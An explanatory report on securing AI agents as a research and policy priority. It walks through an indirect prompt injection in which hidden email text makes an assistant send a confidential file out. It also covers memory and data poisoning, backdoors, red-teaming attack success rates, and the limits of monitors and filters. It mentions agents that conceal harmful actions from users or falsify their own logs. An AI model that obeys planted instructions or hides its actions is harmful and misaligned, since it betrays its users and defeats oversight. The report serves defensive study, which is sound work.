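# Securing AI agents as a national research priority: the policy proposals, their targets and their results

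## What an AI agent is and what it means to secure one

An AI agent is a computer system in which a generative AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, carries out tasks by operating other software. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can send emails, edit files, run code or pay invoices. Companies sell agents that browse the web, write software and handle office correspondence, often working through many steps with little supervision. Agent security means protecting the whole system, the accounts it uses and the people its actions affect. Since 2025, governments and research institutes have proposed standards, guidance and research funding for this work.

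The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) reject definitions based on behaviours such as planning, acting and remembering, because these would include a program that learns to play Atari games, which poses quite different risks. They instead treat an agent as a set of connected components, at least one of them a language model, so that an analyst can examine each component and each connection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits its concern to agents that can cause persistent changes outside themselves. Combining these approaches, an agent is one or more generative models plus software that lets them use tools and take actions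 with lasting effects outside the system. This definition excludes a chatbot that only looks up documents before answering.

### The parts of an agent, and one email

Suppose a company gives an employee an AI assistant with access to her mailbox and the company drive. The assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and puts out text and can do nothing else by itself. The scaffolding, which some engineers call the harness, is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, finds and carries out any tool requests in its output, and feeds the results back. The tools here search mail, read mail, open files and send messages. The memory consists of notes that the scaffolding keeps between sessions. The credentials are the login tokens that let the scaffolding act as the employee. The assistant's surroundings include the mailbox, the drive and anyone who knows her email address.

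One morning the employee asks for a summary of the overnight mail. The scaffolding gives the model the developer's standing instructions, her request and a description of the tools. The model outputs a request to read the new messages, and the scaffolding fetches them and adds their text to the model's input. One message, from a stranger, contains a bland enquiry followed by a paragraph in white type on a white background, with instructions to find next year's confidential price list on the drive and send it to an outside address. The model then outputs a request to search the drive, followed by a request to send an email with an attachment. The scaffolding carries out both, and the employee still gets her summary.

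The drive and the mail server each received a valid request from an account authorized to make it. Nobody guessed a password or exploited a bug in the mail server.

The example also shows why it is hard to define an agent's boundary. The stranger's email was part of the agent's environment until the mail tool copied it into the model's input, where it began steering the agent. Nichols and colleagues suggest several nested boundaries, one for each level of trust, with the user's own agents inside and unknown agents outside. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the assistant is secure, because the same model without access to the drive would have had no price list to send.

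### Four ways the file could get out

The price list could leave the company for quite different reasons, and policy proposals vary in which of them they cover.

In the story, an outsider hijacked the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it over the instructions of its developer or user. The attacker can type the text into the system (direct prompt injection) or hide it in something the agent will read, such as a web page, document or email (indirect prompt injection). When an injection succeeds, the agent pursues the attacker's task with the user's access, which is called agent hijacking.

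*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection works by comparing it with an old attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can fix that flaw because a properly written query keeps commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation to enforce, since it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls the two flaws similar, and they are in the sense that both let data pass for instructions. But David C's objection matters more for policy, because anyone who takes the comparison seriously will expect a fix, and he doubts there will ever be a complete one. He prefers to call the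 model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a delayed form of hijacking called memory poisoning, in which text planted in an email enters the agent's stored notes and affects tasks long after the email is gone. A compromised tool can do similar damage because its output goes directly into the model's input.

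An attacker can tamper with the model before the employee opens the assistant. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the material from which a model learns. NIST describes a cheap way to do this when publishers distribute training data as a list of web addresses: the attacker buys some of the domains and changes the pages' contents. An attacker can also offer a doctored model for others to build on. Either method can produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. If the assistant's model had a backdoor, the stranger's email could activate it with an innocent-looking phrase, and software that scanned messages for planted commands would find none.

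The assistant could also send out the confidential list without a stranger's involvement. Suppose the employee asks it to get a supplier's agreement by Friday, the supplier asks about prices, and the assistant attaches the list because that moves the task along. This is an uninstructed action, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The definition follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber defence agency CISA. Under this definition, an action that results from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor counts as instructed, because somebody directed it, even if not the rightful user. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because the US administration adopted that term for AI in September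 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Agencies and documents changed their names that autumn as a result, including NIST's AI centre, which went from CAISI to CAISSI.

Finally, someone may build or use an agent as a weapon. The stranger might have used his own agent to study the company, write a thousand versions of the email and keep trying until one worked. In this case, the attacker's agent does what its operator wants. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate problem from agent security, as does NIST in its 2026 request for public comment on the subject. Nichols and colleagues include it in agent security, as the protection of third parties from malicious agents. Both choices are defensible, but figures for spending on "agent security" can be meaningfully added together only if they use the same definition.

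These cases can look the same from the outside. The mail server's record shows that the employee's account sent a file at 8:14, but not why. To find the cause, an investigator needs the full input the model received, and perhaps the model's history.

### What each defence can reach

| | Outsider hijacks the agent | Model or training data tampered with | Uninstructed action | Agent built or used to attack |
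|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Makes it less likely | Unreliable | Makes it less likely | Refusals, if the attacker cannot remove them |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits what a break-in yields |
| Deterministic enforcement | Blocks what the rules cover | Blocks what the rules cover | Blocks what the rules cover | Protects the target's systems only |
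| Identity checks | Can screen senders | Little | Little, beyond tracing | Can turn away unknown agents |
| Monitoring | Detects, sometimes in time | Detects the action, rarely the cause | Detects, sometimes in time | Detects attacks on the target |

Model training can make the model less likely to go along with the email. Developers train models to rank their instructions, so that the employee's request takes priority over anything a stranger wrote. This helps, but NIST's researchers have still demonstrated hijacking in tests, and David C advises buyers to distrust any product whose maker promises to stop prompt injection outright. Training is less effective against tampering. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Developers can also counter malicious agents by training models to refuse to help with attacks, but an attacker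 who can modify a model's parameters can train the refusals away.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Summarising mail requires neither access to the drive nor the ability to send messages. An assistant without either could try to follow the planted paragraph and still send nothing. The rule is appealing because it works the same way whether the cause is a hijacking, a backdoor or an over-eager model. David C relays a simple version from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company wouldn't let a stranger search its drive, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search it either.

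Practitioners have a related rule of thumb, which the Frontier Model Forum applies to an email agent much like this one. An agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents this theft. Unfortunately, an assistant that answers customers' questions from company files needs all three, and people want to buy that sort of assistant. One idea is to grant each permission only while a task needs it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Forum lists this as an open research question, partly because many useful tasks recur every day and would need the same permissions each time.

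Deterministic enforcement means fixed rules in ordinary software that block forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. The company could add a rule to the scaffolding that files from the confidential folder go only to company addresses. The scaffolding would check every request to send against the rule, and no wording in the email could alter that check. A more ambitious design called CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs. Text from the stranger's email could then appear in a summary but could not add a step that opens the drive.

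Such rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. A hijacked assistant might paste the prices into the body of a message, where a rule about attachments would miss them. A strict rule also stops the employee from sending the list to the company's outside lawyers, and after this happens a few times she will ask someone to turn the rule off.

An agent identity is a set of credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. An identity check at the drive or the mail server would have let the assistant through, because it really was the employee's assistant. The Frontier Model Forum points out that engineers designed the standard login systems for software that behaves predictably on behalf of a single party. Checking the sender would have helped more if the company had let the assistant process mail only from people it knew, though an attacker could get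 around this by taking over a known account. Credentials let an investigator trace an action to a particular agent, and let a website turn away agents that nobody vouches for.

Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs along with every tool request, because attackers usually need several tries and failed requests are an early sign. Logging can't undo an action such as sending an email, so to prevent the loss, a monitor must be able to block the action before it happens. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this arrangement for network traffic, with a list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway in front of them. The logs also need protection, and Nichols and colleagues warn that records an agent generates about itself may not match what it did.

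A company can also require the employee to approve each outgoing message, which would stop the theft if she looked at the attachment. But she may not look after approving forty messages that day, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through such requests create only an illusion of oversight.

None of these company measures affects an agent running on the attacker's own computer. The company can use its ordinary cyber defences against such an agent. Nichols and colleagues also want research on detecting malicious agents and on sharing intelligence about them.

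### How a government makes this a research priority

Governments can make a subject like this a priority in several ways, which differ greatly in what they commit anyone to. A strategy states what a government wants and which agencies should act, but it usually carries no money of its own. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is an example, and NIST's response shows how slowly such a document turns into agency work. The plan prompted NIST to hold a workshop in May 2026 on handling incidents that involve AI systems, with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on the workshop, came out that November, some sixteen months after the plan, and lists the revision of NIST's incident-response guidelines as future work.

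Agencies use a request for information to gather evidence from outsiders before committing to a course of action. NIST opened its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January and took comments for two months. Among other things, NIST asked which research approaches deserve priority. The answers "may inform" the agency's later work, and NIST offered no funding through the notice.

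An agency funds research by issuing a solicitation, in which it announces a topic and invites researchers to compete for grants or contracts. The agency needs a budget for these awards. In the United States, the president requests funds and Congress appropriates them, so a laboratory cannot yet spend money that appears only in a request or in a bill that has not passed.

A standard sets out an agreed way to build or test something, and companies can usually ignore it unless a law or contract requires it. Purchasing rules are one way to require it. If government departments may buy only agents that meet a given standard, vendors who want the business have a reason to comply and to pay for the necessary research themselves.

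Officials call all of these priorities, so a stricter term is useful. A programme is work with a named responsible body, assigned money or staff, and a stated deliverable. Anything short of that is a proposal, a consultation or guidance. NIST's request for information has a responsible body and a named contact, but it is a consultation because it promises no product beyond the published comments. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are voluntary guidance. A solicitation counts as a programme once an agency has funded it and specified what the winners must produce. This definition measures commitment rather than results, so a programme can meet it and still leave the assistant as easy to fool as before.

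## Tests of agent hijacking and the limits of model-level defences

Researchers test how easily an outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions where the agent will read them and counting how often it follows them. The share of attempts that succeed is called the attack success rate. American officials point to two such tests. NIST's AI centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of a single model in January 2025, and the security company Gray Swan held a public contest targeting 13 models late that year. NIST cited CAISI's research as a demonstration of the risk when it asked for comments on agent security in the Federal Register (2026).

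### The January 2025 evaluation

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that ran on the October 2024 release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the hardest models to hijack at the time. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, reads text planted by an attacker containing instructions for a different task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

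The best of AgentDojo's existing attacks worked 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. They wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measuring them on tasks they had held back, to check that the attacks worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

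Both measurements used the same model. The 11% figure measured only how well it resisted old attacks, so it is of limited use for predicting how well the model would resist new ones.

CAISI also added attacker tasks that AgentDojo lacked: running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with these too. Across five tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since an average gives the innocuous email the same weight as the ransom demand.

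Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so its 81% should not be used as an estimate for current models. The advice on method remains more relevant, and Gray Swan's contest followed much of it.

### The Gray Swan competition

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people on 13 leading models, with at least one success against every model. Officials usually cite these figures. The primary paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact numbers: 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded.

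Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or home automation, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. The contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed in most scenarios, the contestant had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and then write a closing message that gave the user no hint of it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

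Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' rates with their scores on a hard science exam and found only a weak correlation, which could have been due to chance. They put more weight on how each developer trains its models. Buyers who care about hijacking therefore have good reason to compare models, but shouldn't assume that the most capable one is the safest. Contestants hijacked even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

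Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because contestants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Gray Swan had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run in front of their models. But the rates are not a true upper bound, because an expert with the same information would beat them. They are averages over every draft that contestants tried, by beginners as well as experts, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate share of the successes.

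After the contest, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This matters for governments because companies that buy from different vendors may still share a weakness, and an attacker who has broken the best model can expect to break many of the others with the same text.

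### Better scores in 2026, and adaptive attacks

Gray Swan ran further rounds of the contest up to August 2026, and the strongest models improved a great deal. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks carried over from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5.

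This is real progress, but if the scenarios were a random sample of what an attacker might try, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes out of 129 by chance. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

Many companies also run models that are much easier to fool. The American developer Reflection AI tested 11 models with downloadable weights on a variant of AgentDojo, using one fixed attack (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The attack succeeded in under 1% of episodes against several of the best Chinese models, 3.1% against Reflection's own Beam, and 43.4% against the worst model, Inkling 1T. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several model families, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

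All these figures come from attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds and revises the text until it works. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that helps. The research team was mostly from Perplexity, which sells a web-browsing agent, and started from injections that the company had found on real websites over the previous year. When the team replayed these unchanged against seven models on 1,024 tasks, the injections succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of the tasks, depending on the model. An automated attacker then revised each injection for up to 64 attempts, using feedback on why it had failed. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

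The automated attacker had more feedback than most criminals would get, since the test identified which parts of the goal remained unmet after each failed attempt. Chen and colleagues also tested the newest models in their study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, only against unrevised injections. The figures for adapted attacks may therefore overstate the danger to someone using the best model available. But the gap between replayed and adapted attacks is so large that a low score on a fixed test is weak evidence of security by itself. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, in which several AI models work together to devise the attacks.

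A failed adaptive attack is also hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training models to ignore planted instructions, and limits its claims to fixed attacks. An automated search for attacks on the trained model found no initial success to build on. *RAISED* does not treat this as proof of robustness, because a search can stall without feedback even when a weakness exists.

### What a one per cent failure rate means

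When Anthropic put Claude into a browser extension, it reported a success rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk. A short calculation shows why. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

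1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker can send 100 emails for free, and to keep the chance that any of them succeeds down to 1%, a developer would need a defence that fails only about once in 10,000 attempts.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Several tests make it possible to check this because they report success rates for both one attempt and many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. VentureBeat gives rates of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. The table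 compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Source and model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
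| Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

In the first five rows the formula overstates the risk, probably because the average covers tasks with very different success rates. Suppose a 1% average comes from 100 tasks, and attacks always succeed on one and never on the other 99. An attacker who needs one of the 99 will fail however many times he tries. Differences between tasks always make the formula overstate the risk, so it gives an upper limit for an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts.

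The last two rows show what happens when attackers revise their injections, as they do in practice. GPT-5.5 was the most resistant of the seven models to replayed injections, but revised injections succeeded against it more than twice as often as the formula predicts. Single attempts succeeded more often against Sonnet 5, but it resisted revised injections far better. A buyer who compared the two models by the standard test would have ranked them in the wrong order.

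Sending the same text repeatedly is less effective than varying it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a very small model, for which separate attempts were close to independent. Ten varied attempts succeeded at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of one prompt. The model was too weak for these results to show much about how the best models behave.

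Defenders can also stop attempts from being independent. As David C pointed out, failed attempts leave traces, and a company that blocks a sender after three suspicious emails doesn't face a hundred attempts. The attacker can respond by sending one email to each of 100 companies, so that no company sees a pattern. If the companies all use the same model, their failures won't be independent either, because a text that works on one copy will probably work on many of the others.

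Reflection AI publishes both Beam's attack success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It commissioned Gray Swan to attack the model with an automated red-teaming system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. In the part of the testing that included indirect prompt injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios. A regulator who asks only for the attack success rate will therefore get the figure that makes the model look safer.

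### The case for safeguards outside the model

The tests so far have concerned whether an attacker can make the model obey. What the attacker gains depends on what the agent can access, as the price list showed. Even the success rate may differ between setups that use the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no extra safeguards, but that in the graphical interface the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

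Perplexity made the fullest argument for safeguards outside the model in one of many responses to NIST's request for comments. Its response, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), begins, like David C, with the missing boundary between instructions and data. The scaffolding labels each piece of input with its role, such as developer, user or tool output, but the model respects those labels only because it has learned to. Li and colleagues add that models tend to give more weight to recent text and that training rewards them for complying with the latest request, both of which can help an attacker whose text arrives last.

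Perplexity concludes that an agent needs at least one layer of deterministic enforcement, such as a list of permitted tools or a cap on the number of payments or deletions. The Frontier Model Forum also wants fixed limits outside the model. Perplexity sells agents rather than the leading models, so it has some interest in moving attention away from the model. The Forum's members make the leading models, so their agreement is harder to attribute to self-interest.

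Dziemian and colleagues take the same view, based on the contest results. Because one family of attacks worked in half the scenarios and on nine models, they reason that the weakness probably lies in how language models generally follow instructions, and that better training of any single model won't remove it.

Practice has lagged behind. In late 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a closed workshop in Washington for lawyers, former officials, technologists and researchers. Its report, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), records their view that organisations "still rely heavily on model-centric guardrails" and leave weaknesses in the surrounding system unaddressed. Participants also thought that governance was further along for model risks than for agent risks. Some wanted narrow permissions, a budget for each run, isolated tools and human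 sign-off for high-impact actions. These are the impressions of one invited group rather than survey results, but they fit the published numbers, most of which are scores for models.

### What fixed rules cannot judge

Suppose the employee asks her assistant to pay the invoices in her inbox. The names and amounts have to come from emails that outsiders wrote. A rule can cap each payment or restrict payments to known suppliers, but it can't distinguish a genuine new supplier's first invoice from a fraudulent one. A person or a system has to read the email and judge whether it makes sense.

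Li and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in discussing CaMeL, the design that turns a request into a small program. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan, while a second reads the untrusted material but cannot trigger privileged actions. This works when someone can specify in advance which sequences of steps are legitimate, but nobody knows how to do that for an agent that accepts any request. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that fixed controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and recommends adding detectors and other AI-based checks.

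Some hijackings also involve no action that a rule could forbid. Marking the deadline email as read, for example, is a normal task for an email assistant. If the attacker wants only to change what the agent tells its user, there may be no tool request to check. Models are worst at resisting these attacks. Against Sonnet 5, the adaptive attacker that Chen and colleagues built achieved 41% of the goals that needed only a false answer, and 8% of those that required changing something in the user's files or accounts. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%. A false answer can still cost the user money if it gives the wrong bank details for a transfer that she then makes herself.

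So model robustness still matters, as Li and colleagues say. Both sides would use both kinds of defence, but they disagree about which to rely on mainly when a mistake would be serious. Perplexity has the better argument there, because a company can know what a payment cap will do but can only estimate what a model will do. The cap doesn't help with the false summary, though, and the model's judgement may be the only defence against it.

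### The cost in usefulness

The easiest defence to add is a paragraph in the developer's instructions that tells the agent to treat whatever its tools return as data. When Reflection AI added one to its scaffolding, the attack success rate against Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, with no loss on ordinary tasks. For Beam it fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped by one percentage point on one benchmark and rose by 1.7 points, or a single task, on another. But Reflection used one fixed attack and did not adapt it to the new paragraph. On the small model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a similar paragraph lowered the success rate of an attacker with ten attempts only from 99.6% to 99.4%.

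An agent can also have a low hijacking rate and be of little use. Nemotron 3 Ultra was hijacked in only 1.2% of episodes on Reflection's version of AgentDojo, but it completed 61% of ordinary tasks, against about 90% for the best models. On the second benchmark it completed 22%. Reflection attributes the low hijacking rate partly to the agent not acting at all.

Detectors scan incoming material for planted instructions before the agent sees it. Their main drawback is false alarms. Chen and colleagues asked leading models to classify web pages, and the most accurate, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. A much smaller detector that they trained for this task wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4%, depending on the page format, at a small fraction of the price. It had an advantage, however, because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

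Even the lowest of those rates causes problems, because harmless pages vastly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection, and an agent reads 10,000 pages. A detector that catches all ten attacks and wrongly flags 1.35% of the other pages will raise about 145 alarms, of which 135 are false. If the agent skips every flagged page, it loses far more harmless pages than hostile ones, and if it asks the user about each one, the user will soon stop reading the requests.

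Detection is also limited because a model that can recognise an attack may still obey it while working on another task. In three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page containing it as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked separately. This is some reason to run the check as a separate step.

Restricting an agent's access limits what it can do for the user. Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. It can then compare prices but can't check the user's orders. Others stop the agent from opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can send out stolen data in a specially made address. This also blocks legitimate private links, such as one from a colleague.

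Approving an agent's actions takes attention, which users have in limited supply. Li and colleagues suggest that users set a tolerance for risk, so that the agent asks for approval only when an action exceeds it, and that the agent learn from past approvals which questions are worth asking. They leave this as a research problem. The approach still requires an estimate of how risky an unfamiliar action is. If a language model makes that estimate after reading an attacker's email, the attacker can try to influence the estimate too.

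## The 2025 research map from Schmidt Sciences, RAND and Palo Alto Networks

Narrow permissions, reliable records and realistic tests depend on tools, many of which nobody has built. In June 2025, three American organisations published a list of what was missing. Each supplied one author: Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit research funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt; Sella Nevo of RAND, a policy research institute; and Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products.

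The three organisations convened a workshop of researchers from companies and universities. Parallel groups discussed architecture, measurement and the future of cyberattacks, answering set questions about what could go wrong and what was holding up progress. Nichols and colleagues turned the discussions into 38 projects under ten security goals. They label each project as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need, and give some projects two labels. The labels are approximate, but they could help a government decide whether a project needs university grants or software development.

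The list follows from their view of an agent as a "compound system" of connected parts. An analyst can always add a new part to such a system, whereas a definition based on particular algorithms would soon go out of date. Security engineers already know how to protect a mail server, so when they examine the employee's assistant they can reuse that knowledge and concentrate on the model and its connections. If the vendor swaps in a new model, they need to re-examine only that model and the parts connected to it. But checking each part isn't enough, because in the price-list theft the drive, the mail server and the scaffolding all worked as intended.

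### Assumptions that agents break

Nichols and colleagues expect agents to undermine five assumptions behind current security practice:

- A person makes the critical decisions or notices when something looks wrong. An agent can finish a task before anyone looks.
- Users and programs behave in predictable ways, so unusual behaviour is a warning sign. Agents learn, and may do unexpected things for harmless reasons.
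- A central system can monitor and control everything. Agents may run in many places at once.
- Clear boundaries separate trusted systems from untrusted ones. An agent works on both sides, as the assistant does when it reads a stranger's email and then searches the company drive.
- Logs show what happened. An agent's own records may be wrong or hard to interpret, or someone may alter them before an investigator checks.

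Some of these problems predate agents. Many companies were already moving away from fixed boundaries towards "zero trust", in which a system checks every request wherever it comes from. But the map cites a survey of 4,000 IT companies in which only 18% had put all the elements of zero trust in place, so most companies will be adding agents to networks that still rely partly on the old boundaries. A company can still require a person to approve large payments, even if it can't expect her to read forty requests a day with care, so Nichols and colleagues go too far in calling the human in the loop obsolete.

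### Protecting the agent from attack

The map groups its projects into three pillars. The first covers keeping attackers from taking over an agent, and restoring the agent if they succeed. Nine of its 15 projects are labeled engineering, which suggests that developers could start on much of the work without waiting for a scientific advance.

One of the nine is an agent bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program so that a company can check which of its products contain a flawed component. The version for agents would also list the model, its training data, the tools and the memory. If researchers found a backdoor in a model, the employee's company could look up whether her assistant used it. Someone first has to draft a standard format. Nichols and colleagues want each entry to serve a stated purpose, such as tracing where a model came from or auditing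 permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents*, a blog post by the company's co-author, points to a more basic obstacle, the industry's lack of a common system for identifying models.

Each entry in such a list has to refer to something definite, so the bill of materials depends on another engineering project, agent versioning. Copies of the assistant start out identical but accumulate different memories, and even a small change to a model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour, so a version number can't identify an agent as exactly as it identifies an ordinary program. Nichols and colleagues suggest recording whatever stays fixed, such as the source code and settings, and then running a standard set of tests to profile how the agent behaves. A changed profile would show that the company now has a different agent, at least for the tasks tested.

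Calling this an engineering need looks optimistic, because nobody knows which tests would catch the changes that matter. A model can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still be weak against an attacker who adapts.

Companies could avoid part of the problem with disposable agents, which start each task as a fresh copy of a checked template and are deleted afterwards. Deleting the assistant would erase any instruction an attacker had planted in its memory, but also anything useful it had learned about the employee's work, unless the developer stored that separately. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that this separate store would need its own protection against tampering.

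### Protecting what the user entrusted to it

The second pillar concerns agents that already have legitimate access to a user's money, credentials and private information. It also covers whether they pursue the user's goal. Nichols and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to compare health insurance plans. If the agent misses an important drawback, it has done the job badly but still pursued the user's goal. If someone has set it up to favour one plan, and it looks only for arguments for that plan, it has betrayed the goal, even if the user would have picked that plan anyway. Ordinary access controls can't distinguish these cases, because the agent may open the same web pages in both.

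Flexible authorisation would let the user specify how an agent may use its access. The simplest limits are an expiry date, a maximum number of emails or a ceiling on each payment. Perplexity later recommended the same deterministic enforcement to NIST. Nichols and colleagues call flexible authorisation an engineering need, since many specialised systems already have such limits but no framework applies them across general-purpose agents. They also want a shared classification of agent actions, which they class as a research need. It would record, for instance, whether an action costs money or can be undone, so developers wouldn't have to write new rules for every product.

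A more speculative research project would make an agent's credentials stop working if someone altered its code or model. Some computers have a security chip that works similarly, constructing secret keys from the machine's hardware configuration so that anyone who changes the hardware loses access to the secrets. For an agent, developers would have to decide what information to build the key from. A prompt injection changes neither the code nor the model, so a key built from those two would still work for a hijacked assistant. If the key also depended on everything the model reads, it would fail whenever a new email arrived. Developers would also need a way to install legitimate updates without letting attackers use the same method.

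Tamper-proof logs guard against an agent that tries to hide what it did. The scaffolding, rather than the model, writes each action to a record that accepts additions but no changes, and signs it with a key that the agent can't reach. Nichols and colleagues call this an engineering need and say that it requires only known techniques in a new setting. It is probably the closest to being ready of the projects described here. If the log included the model's inputs, an investigator of the price-list theft could see that the stranger's email arrived just before the assistant searched the drive.

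She might have to read thousands of lines to find it. A language model could summarise the log for her, but such summaries tend to be unreliable, so the map treats trustworthy summaries as a research need. Producing them should be easier than making AI accurate in general, because the log contains everything the summary needs. But the log also contains the attacker's text, and the email that fooled the assistant might fool the summariser too.

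### Protecting everyone else

The third pillar covers agents built for attacks. Eight of its nine projects are labeled as research. Nichols and colleagues write that defenders in 2025 had few malicious agents on which to test a detector.

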